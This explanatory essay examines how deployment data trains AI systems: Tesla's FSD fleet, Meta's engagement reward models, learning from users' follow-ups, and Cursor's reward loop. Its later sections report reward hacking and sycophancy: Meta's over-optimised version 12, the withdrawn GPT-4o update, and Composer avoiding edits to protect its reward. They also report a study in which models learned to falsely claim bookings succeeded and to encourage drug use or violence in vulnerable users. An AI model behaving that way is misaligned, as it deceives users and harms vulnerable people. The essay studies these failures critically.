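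| Service | About 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida; Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas, and in Miami from 10 December | 11 US metropolitan areas (May 2026) |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Detailed maps | Unnecessary, according to Musk | Made before each launch |

Waymo remains ahead of Tesla in paid driverless rides and in the number of cities served. It reached large-scale driverless service first, with a fiftieth of the miles that Tesla had from supervised driving. This counts against the strong claim that deployment data is decisive, but it doesn't show that the extra miles are useless, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

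The best argument for volume is about rare events, as it was with search queries. Suppose something dangerous happens once in 10 million miles. Tesla's fleet, at 29 million miles a day, would encounter it about three times a day. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions millions of road miles a week. If that means four million, Waymo's taxis would encounter the same event about once every two and a half weeks. The extra encounters help Tesla only if a trigger saves a clip of the event and someone uses it.

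Waymo makes up part of the difference in simulation, where it has driven tens of billions of miles. Replaying recordings is of limited use because the other cars don't react to the simulated car. Waymo instead simulates traffic that does react, so engineers can stage a car cutting across three lanes thousands of times and see what happens. A program Waymo calls the Critic checks both real and simulated miles for bad driving, including broken traffic laws and uncomfortable braking. Here, too, the operator chooses what counts as bad. The simulator's quality is limited by how well it imitates other drivers, and building that imitation takes real data.

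Sensors are the most obvious confounding factor. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar works through fog, so a Waymo car directly measures some of what a Tesla has to infer from video. Tesla may need many more examples to reach the same reliability with cameras alone, in which case part of its larger dataset makes up for the missing sensors.

Waymo and Tesla also differ in their use of maps, though less clearly than Musk has suggested. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps and compare them with what the sensors detect. Musk has called such local solutions "quite fragile" and said that Tesla's software would work without high-precision maps. But former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed the Austin robotaxi zone for months before the June 2025 launch, and that annotators marked up its stop lights and road signs. One of them said the team had trained the car for a restricted zone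 and added, "You can't get creative outside of that." Four former employees thought that expanding safely could take years.

Supervision also changes what developers can learn from a mile. When a driver grabs the wheel in front of a pedestrian, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped. Drivers also tend to switch assistance off where they distrust it, and according to Tesla's own figures, people use FSD mostly on highways. Ten billion supervised miles therefore contain fewer difficult city junctions than one would expect from the total.

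Supervision also makes it hard to test whether this data has made FSD safer, because Tesla's crash statistics cover the software and an attentive human together. For much of 2025 the company said that cars using its systems were ten times safer than the average driver. But it was comparing its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with a national count of crashes that needed a tow truck, which includes much milder ones. A former NHTSA statistician did a like-for-like comparison for Reuters and found they were about three times safer. That comparison was still between Teslas averaging four years old and a national fleet averaging nearly thirteen.

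Two screens in the Utah office showed how many miles FSD drove between interventions, and one former annotator recalled that the number "would go up and down like the stock market". With each update, some behaviours improved while others got worse. This is a recollection of a few months in one office, but it doesn't look like steady improvement driven by growing data.

### Whose clips get attention

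In 2024 Business Insider published several accounts by people who label Tesla's footage, nearly all of them anonymous. For one report it spoke to more than a dozen current and former workers, according to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*. They said that clips from Musk's cars were meticulously scrutinised, and several said they had worked specifically on footage from the roads around his companies' offices. Three workers described separate queues for footage from "VIP" drivers, meaning people likely to post videos of their trips online.

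One former employee said the work on Musk's routes "felt dishonest". Some others offered a more innocent explanation, that people who make videos about FSD push it to its limits, so their trips contain more of the hard cases engineers need. Both may be true. Either way, the software would tend to work best on the roads that potential customers see in videos, and Electrek notes that Musk often told people to watch those videos.

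InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* describes another of the reports, which drew on interviews with 17 current and former annotators. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*, seven workers said that Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of traffic rules, and some recalled being told to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs. The stated aim was a car that drives like a human and doesn't just follow rules. An annotator who still worked at Tesla gave the same account of the signs in a first-person essay and said that managers often dismissed concerns. Tesla had not responded to Business Insider about the essay when Driving.co.uk published *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being part of 'dystopian company'*.

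Leaving a sign out of a clip's labels is different from teaching a car to disobey it, but the result can be similar. Suppose a planner is trained on clips of drivers who want to turn right at a red light. Most wait where a sign forbids the turn, and most go where there is no sign. If the labels include the sign, a planner that relies on them can learn the difference. If annotators skip it, nothing in the labels distinguishes the two kinds of junction, and the planner may learn to go at both. A planner that works directly from video could still learn to recognise the sign, so the effect of telling annotators to ignore it depends on how the software uses labels.

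The later Reuters investigation supports part of this account. Five former annotators said their priorities shifted with directives from Musk and engineers. Four said new projects often began with a news report or a social media post. One project dealt with glare, after a video showed light from a passenger's watch blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. Another dealt with railway crossings, after reports that Teslas had failed to stop at them. Before Tesla unveiled the Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, annotators spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road lines along the short route the cars would follow.

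Responding to public complaints is a reasonable way to find faults, but it directs work towards failures that somebody filmed. Five of the annotators said that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, but that engineers and more senior staff treated this as a low priority. One had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

Tesla handled near misses with pedestrians differently. A special team in California worked on them, and the company restricted who could see the footage. So Tesla evidently sorted failures by seriousness and ranked speeding low.

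Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions either. Reuters relied on the workers' descriptions and did not see the videos. Its article doesn't mention the VIP queues or the road signs, so those two claims still rest on the 2024 accounts.

### Rolling through stop signs

A behaviour that a system has learned from data can be much harder to remove than one that engineers have programmed. In early 2022 Tesla recalled cars running a trial version of FSD because a programmed setting let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Engineers had written that behaviour explicitly, so Tesla was able to switch it off with a software update.

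Later versions learned to drive largely by imitating people. Many people roll through a stop sign when nothing is coming, so a system that imitates them faithfully will do the same. Engineers can no longer switch this off with a setting, so they have to change what the system learns from or add something that overrides it.

One option is to give the lawful examples more weight in training. Suppose only 0.5% of recorded stops are complete, so that a million recordings contain 5,000 complete stops and 995,000 rolling ones. For the complete stops to supply half of the training signal, each must count 199 times as much as a rolling one. A system that reproduced this mixture would still roll through half the time. Raising the complete stops' share to 90% would require a weight of 1,791.

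Heavy weighting makes the outcome depend on very few recordings. The million recordings would carry about as much statistical information as 19,900 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample. Many of the 5,000 drivers probably stopped because a pedestrian was crossing or another car was coming. The system could learn from those clips to stop when someone is in the way, which it should be doing already. Engineers need recordings of complete stops at empty junctions, which would be rarer still.

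They could instead delete the rolling stops, stage complete ones with paid drivers, or penalise rolling in simulation. They could also check the planner's output against a rule. Waymo describes a separate system in its cars that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that fail. Such a check lets the operator forbid something that nearly every driver in the data does, but it can't make the planner good at what it should do instead, so the car might stop lawfully and then hesitate too long.

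The operator chooses whether to use any of these remedies. The recordings would make rolling the default, so the released car would roll unless someone at the company decides that it shouldn't.

### The federal investigation

NHTSA has been investigating FSD's compliance with traffic law since October 2025. Its opening document (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million Teslas and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports involve cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red, which suggests that failure to detect the light was not the only problem.

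Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but the document doesn't say how. Tesla might have corrected a map, which would help only in Joppa, or trained on clips from that junction, which might also help at similar junctions elsewhere.

In December 2025 the agency asked Tesla for much more. By then it had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 crash reports that companies must file. In its letter (2025), NHTSA requested the miles driven with FSD on and off, the version of the map data at each incident, and every software change related to the problem. It also asked whether Tesla planned a recall and, if not, why not. The agency later extended the deadline to 23 February 2026 while Tesla went through thousands of records, according to CBT News' *Tesla gets extension in federal probe of Full Self-Driving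 violations*.

In May 2026, Reuters counted the investigation among four that NHTSA still had open into Tesla's driver-assistance systems. It began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. Electrek reported that a separate investigation, into crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, moved to the next stage in March. Neither NHTSA document links the violations to how Tesla selects or labels its data, and the annotators' accounts don't establish such a link.

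On 9 October 2026 NHTSA (2026) began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. There are no reported crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is right, takeovers won't alert Tesla to these cases, at least in a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

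## Chat and coding assistants: how conversations become training signals

Users of chat assistants often type what is wrong with a response, such as "shorter, please" or "that's the wrong file", whereas a car running FSD records when the driver takes over but not why. Meta had millions of conversations with its AI characters and wanted to increase engagement, but it relied mainly on paid annotators to judge responses. Its engineers found users' reactions informative but unsafe to train on directly. Other researchers have developed ways to learn from users' follow-up messages, and Cursor retrains its coding models on users' reactions several times a day.

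### How Meta scored a response

Meta tracked two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly the share of days in a test week on which the average user was active. Depth is the average amount of engagement over the week among people who engaged at all. Meta can't train a model directly on either measure, because it learns them only after many people have used a version for a week. Nie and colleagues therefore trained reward models, which can score a response as soon as the chat model has written it.

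The main reward model learned from annotators, who saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and picked the more engaging one. For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

loss = −ln σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

As before, σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability of a preference. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Training therefore mostly corrects the comparisons that the model gets badly wrong.

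Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding ten points to both responses' scores doesn't change it. Scores for different conversations therefore aren't comparable, which caused a problem when Meta wanted to find prompts that its chat model handled badly. Meta first picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, but long conversations consistently scored lower, and role-play and romantic prompts ended up over-represented by a factor of four. It then switched to prompts on which the scores of alternative responses varied most.

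Annotators often disagreed about what was engaging. When three people judged the same pairs, a trained reward model predicted a randomly chosen annotator's verdict about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. It predicted unanimous verdicts 71% of the time, up from 67%.

The comparisons also became outdated quickly. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of the comparisons in that batch, but on only 57.2% of those in the 18 October batch. When Meta added the October data, the second figure rose to 72.1%. This may partly explain why training on fresh prompts beat training on older ones on both depth and breadth (the latter by 1.6%).

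### From scores to a new version

Meta first used the scores for rejection sampling. For each prompt from recent traffic, a model generated several responses, the reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring one went into the fine-tuning set if its score passed a threshold.

After fine-tuning, Meta ran a small round of direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make urgent fixes to safety and style. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss as above, but replaces the score *r* with β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the model being trained assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability a frozen copy assigns to it, and β is a constant. Reducing the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one.

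The last stage was reinforcement learning. The chat model wrote new responses to real conversations that Meta had cut off partway through, and training favoured responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier model. Meta first used a version of DPO, then switched to a method that uses the scores of all the responses to a prompt, which raised breadth by 1.52%. Because the conversations were cut off, training never included users' replies to the new responses. Meta saw real replies only after releasing the model.

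Annotators could also steer particular behaviours. They labelled responses that broke a character's instructions and rewrote some of those responses. The rate of such violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% by version 15.

Training for social chat made the model worse at other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, the score fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. Version 7 came before the public launch, so public users' data can't have contributed much to these losses. But they show that a company can raise engagement while making a model worse at tasks that can be marked right or wrong.

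### Version 12

Version 12 was the only setback among the eight versions that Meta released after the launch. It lowered depth by 2.9% and left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%). Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 later raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%.

Before each release, Meta checked how often its reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old version's. This win rate had usually been between 50% and 65% for successful versions. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic, which would have made it the best version so far if the reward model had been right. In conversations with Meta's testers and contractors, its win rate was only 43.7%.

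Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards responses that received high but unreliable scores from the reward model. Emoji use also spiked around versions 11 and 12. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This rule of thumb is based on a small number of releases.

Removing a reward model's incentive for an unwanted behaviour may not stop that behaviour from increasing. In one experiment, Meta stripped all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so responses could not score higher for containing them. The chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the conversations used as prompts, because a language model tends to copy the style of earlier messages. An operator that wants fewer emojis therefore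 has to remove them from the prompts as well as from the text the reward model scores.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a response. Two of them, which predicted a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found four biases that made such predictors unsafe as direct targets for reinforcement learning:

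- **Delay.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows it. The predictor therefore scores long answers above useful questions.
- **Endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained on this would learn to flatter people, much like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.
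- **Different activities.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can score well by recognising the activity, without judging the response at all.
- **Earlier mood.** The predictor relies too much on whether the user already seemed satisfied, and too little on the latest response.

In the first, second and fourth cases, the user is reacting to the whole conversation, but training applies that reaction to one message. The third case would still occur even if every user rated every message carefully.

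Meta kept the two predictors but used them only to help rank candidates in rejection sampling. This limits the damage from the predictors' errors, because ranking can only choose among a handful of responses a model has already written. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model as long as the score goes up, so it is much more likely to produce responses that score well only because the predictor is wrong.

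Annotators' comparisons had their own biases. Meta's characters often answered Hindi speakers in English or added unrequested English translations, and the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. Meta built training sets from failures in live traffic, but it also needed extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a hard test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

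### Learning from the next message

Follow-up messages contain more information than thumbs-down ratings, and users send far more of them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 26.5% of the messages retried the same request with some feedback, such as "add more detail", and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth exchange in a conversation, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

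Jin and colleagues trained a small Llama model on this material in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites its unsatisfactory response using the user's follow-up, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. For instance, if the user asked for statistics, the rewrite includes them. The second method handles requests that received no feedback. A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short profile, and a reward model uses the profile to pick the best and worst of 64 candidate responses for DPO.

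To find out what the profiles contributed, the team also trained a model on the same prompts with a reward model that knew nothing about the user. An OpenAI model then compared each trained model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones:

| Training | Wins on personalisation | Wins overall | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 38.2% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites based on follow-ups | 54.6% | 52.0% | 35.2% |
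| Rewards without a user profile | 52.7% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards with a user profile | 61.0% | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Information about the user made responses more personal but hardly changed general answer quality, which AlpacaEval measures. Nearly all of the large gain on AlpacaEval came from reinforcement learning with a ready-made reward model. Users still supplied the prompts, and the experiment doesn't test whether other prompts would have worked as well.

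The follow-ups also needed heavy filtering. The rewrites improved results on WildChat users by 23.4 points when a reward model had removed the poor ones, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten heavy users, so an operator with many occasional users may learn more than one with a few heavy users.

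Kleine Buening and colleagues do without a reward model. Their method, self-distillation, relies on the fact that a model can usually correct itself once it has seen a complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes and then adds a sentence. The user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The researchers show the model this objection and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for a word is

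ln(probability after seeing the follow-up / probability before)

If the probability of the first unwanted word falls from 60% to 3%, the signal is ln(0.05), or about −3, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. "Yes" remains likely, so training changes it little. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

How an operator trains on conversations can matter more than whether it has them. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the answers in logged conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. One reason for the drop is that many of the answers came from older models and had annoyed users. Self-distillation on the same conversations instead raised the score to 46.1%.

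Selection helped here as well. The conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat that other researchers had picked for signs of feedback. Training a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on these conversations raised its AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points. A random sample of the same size raised the score by 1.4 points and slightly worsened the model's performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

The method also adapts quickly to individuals. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's taste, the model soon adapted to the new preference. The same speed would help someone who wanted to train a personal assistant to ignore its safety rules, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a sincere correction from such an attempt.

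### What users know, and what they can't see

A capable model can find many of its own mistakes, so it isn't obvious that users' complaints add much. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by asking models to improve faulty responses with and without the user's complaint. One set of tests used planted errors, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and another used real complaints from public conversations.

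| Model making the revision | Errors | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, and it helped the weaker one more. The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. With real complaints, a revision counted as a fix if it addressed what the user had said, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic marking of these cases. The study tested revisions of single responses and did not train a model on them.

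Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions without showing it the complaint. In real cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen had. If reward models share this weakness, a filter like the one Jin and colleagues used could discard some of the corrections that only a user could have supplied. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge, so it could miss part of the benefit.

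Complaints also differ in how widely they apply. One model classified about 48% of the real complaints as ones that would matter to anyone asking the same question. The rest reflected individual preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe made vegan. If an operator trains its general model on those, it imposes one person's preferences on everyone.

Sincere feedback can still be wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave very small language models a job in a simulated online shop and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. When the judge had access to the true outcome, a model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. When the judge was a second model that read the simulated customers' reactions, scores in three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of those runs, the judge had accepted one to three failed attempts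 because the customer had politely thanked the assistant for trying.

A stricter judge, which counted only clear verdicts, kept the scores of four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so those four runs learned from about two attempts a day. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp did not establish why.

A second experiment used the models as customer service agents. The simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they thanked the agent for cancelling a flight that it had not cancelled. The judge recognised their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%.

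These are tiny models with simulated users, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase, so a handful of bad examples could undo it. A large operator pools far more data, so its models wouldn't degrade as quickly. But its customers still can't report failures they can't see. Like the airline customer, a user who asks for a legal summary or a medical explanation often can't tell when the answer is wrong.

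### Cursor's fast loop

Programmers can see more of the outcome because they can run the code, and they can keep or delete it. Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step take 1.5 to 2 hours. The training method requires this speed because it estimates how to improve a model from that model's own suggestions. Once training has changed the model, the old suggestions no longer show how it behaves.

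The model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The gain came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes Tab less distracting, but it doesn't show that Tab got better at writing code.

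Acceptance can also be a misleading target. GitHub originally trained its Copilot assistant to maximise acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. It now also counts the characters that stay in the programmer's code, so a suggestion that someone accepts and deletes a minute later no longer looks like a success.

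Cursor uses several signals of this kind for Composer, the model that carries out whole coding tasks. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are small, though useful for a product with so many users.

The loop has also produced odd behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have made fewer and fewer edits, so Cursor changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictor, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. In both cases, how readily the model asked questions depended on how the company had attached rewards to messages, regardless of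 what users thought of being asked.

### Is this data decisive for the leading assistants?

Claude competes with the best models from OpenAI and Google despite having far fewer consumer users. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. This suggests that the number of consumer conversations is not decisive, but other deployment data may still matter. Anthropic has a strong base of business users, whose work may be more useful for training than casual chat, although consent settings and contracts limit what any operator can train on.

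Composer is stronger evidence for the value of deployment data, but Cursor added that data late. Cursor started from an open-source model, trained it further on code and with reinforcement learning, and then specialised it on real usage, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes the progress from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 to coding-specific pretraining, large-scale reinforcement learning and synthetic data. In mid-2026, Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings on an index of coding agents. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Nobody has published a version of Composer trained without user data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed to these results.

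Investors evidently saw value in the data. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, for $60 billion according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). PitchBook (2026) believes SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, its data flywheel and its distribution. Cursor (2026) emphasised the access it would gain to SpaceX's computing power. Because the price covers the whole deal, we can't use it to work out what the data alone is worth.

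When software can check the result, developers have strong substitutes for user data. Kongsilp's shopping models learned faster and more reliably from true outcomes than from customers' reactions. But success on some tasks didn't guarantee success on others. In the customer-service experiment, the larger model was trained only on verified successes. It improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it wasn't trained on.

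Operators can also build a checker where none exists. To improve Copilot's suggested edits, GitHub designed a grader to rate their quality. This let GitHub train on a large body of code without waiting for users to accept or reject edits. As with a reward model, the company has to decide what the grader should count as good.

Paid experts are the main substitute where quality is a matter of judgment, and Meta preferred them even for measuring how engaging a chat was. Data that looks like user feedback can also depend on their work. Jin and colleagues report that training on corrections from simulated users raised a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew which steps of a solution were wrong because human annotators had already marked them.

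Simulated users are the most direct replacement for real ones. *UserRL* (2025) offers eight environments in which a model practises with users played by another language model, and reports that the skills carried over to real users in some evaluations. Cursor's engineers are more sceptical, since any error in the simulated user becomes an error in what the model learns. A simulation is also unlikely to include needs its designers haven't thought of, such as those of Meta's Hindi speakers.

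### The "era of experience"

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have made a broader argument for learning from use. As Jin and colleagues summarise it, high-quality human data is running out, and a system that only imitates people can't go beyond what people know. Further progress would then require an "era of experience", in which AI systems keep learning from their own interactions with the world. Jin and colleagues add that conversations with users should be central to this experience, because the systems exist to help people.

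There is some evidence that users' conversations add information missing from other training data. Requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were more varied than those in two widely used sets of annotated feedback. A fixed dataset also doesn't reflect later changes in people's needs, and no automatic test can establish whether a condolence letter has the right tone for a particular family.

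But a model can also learn from experience without users. It can write a program, run it and learn from the failure, and it can do this millions of times. Silver and Sutton's argument therefore supports investing in simulators and automatic checks at least as much as it supports collecting conversations.

User feedback is also hard to use for teaching a model things that humans don't know. Users can tell a model that its proof is hard to follow, but most can't tell it that step 40 is false. The experiments so far also still depend on the older kind of training. Jin and colleagues got little from users' follow-ups until they filtered them with a ready-made reward model.

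Jin and colleagues worked with a fixed set of old conversations, and they expect much larger gains from a deployed model that learns continuously from its own users. Cursor already runs such a loop, and has published improvements of about 2% for Composer's edits and 3% for follow-ups.

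## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval and attention

A model that learns continuously from its users needs a score to maximise. The easiest scores to collect are engagement and approval, such as hearts and thumbs-up. Both partly reflect how well a product serves people, since wrong answers annoy them and may drive them away. But people also approve of some replies that are bad for them, and training that rewards approval can make those replies more common.

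Users' approval differs from their interests for several reasons. People like to hear that they are right. They usually rate a reply within seconds, long before they know whether the advice worked, and they can't rate mistakes they don't see. Training on engagement has a further problem, because someone who gets a complete answer in one message spends less time with the product than someone who needs ten.

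Training on approval tends to widen the gap between approval and quality. When a model is weak, people mostly dislike its replies because they are wrong or useless, so training on approval fixes real faults. As those faults become rarer, praising the user may become the easiest remaining way to raise approval. Approval then keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. When the target is a reward model's score, machine learning researchers call this over-optimisation. It happened with version 12 of Meta's chat model, which the reward model scored far too highly.

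### How much weight is too much?

Suppose an operator scores each reply with

reward = (1 − λ) × quality + λ × approval

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid reply has a quality of 0.9 and an approval of 0.6, and a flattering reply has a quality of 0.5 and an approval of 0.75. The candid reply earns 0.9 − 0.3λ and the flattering one earns 0.5 + 0.25λ. The two are equal when λ = 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. Below that value training favours candour, and above it training favours flattery. The users' tastes are the same in both cases. The operator sets λ.

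The threshold of 0.73 applies only if the model chooses between two replies. It could also write a third that mentions the plan's main flaw and plays down the others, with a quality of 0.85 and an approval of 0.7. This reply scores higher than the candid one once λ exceeds a third. At λ = 0.5 it scores 0.775, compared with 0.75 for the candid reply and 0.625 for the flattering one. An operator that checks only for gross flattery would not catch this third reply.

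The threshold also depends on how well the operator measures quality. If the operator scores the flattering reply's quality at 0.7 when the true figure is 0.5, flattery wins once λ exceeds about 0.57. An operator with λ fixed at 0.6 could therefore end up with a flattering model because of a change to its quality score.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic update it withdrew in April 2025. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on 2 May, describes the training in more detail.

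OpenAI rewards its models for several things at once, including correctness, safety, users' approval and compliance with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the example above, the company had raised λ without meaning to favour flattery.

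This explanation is plausible, but neither account gives the weights or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the ratings may have caused most of the problem or only some of it. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The new model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. 500 million people used the product every week. OpenAI's automated tests had generally produced good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers disliked the change in tone and style, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, so managers had only a vague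 concern to weigh against the good test results.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its release rules, committing to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce updates more openly, with their known limitations. Under these rules, the judgment of OpenAI's staff can outweigh users' immediate reactions.

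### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on approval could have much larger effects. The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, collected conversations with the new version, and repeated the process.

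In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In a therapy scenario, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. In a political scenario, it learned to agree with users' opinions, however extreme.

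These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Meta model.

The researchers built part of this result into the experiment by instructing the simulated users to reward bad replies. They concede that one of their scenarios, in which users are unsure about doing something harmful and then enjoy it, is unrealistic. But they did not tell the model how to win approval. It found the harmful replies through random variation, despite safety training that discouraged them.

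A second version of the therapy experiment is more worrying, because bad feedback from only a few users was enough to make the model give harmful advice. Williams and colleagues made 2% of the users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and had the other 98% reward sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% but still advised everyone else well.

If the model can tell the vulnerable 2% of users from the other 98%, the larger group's ratings determine only how the model treats that group. Suppose sensible advice earns 1 point from an ordinary user and 0 from a vulnerable one, while harmful encouragement earns the reverse. A model that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.98. A model that gives harmful encouragement to vulnerable users and sensible advice to everyone else averages 1.

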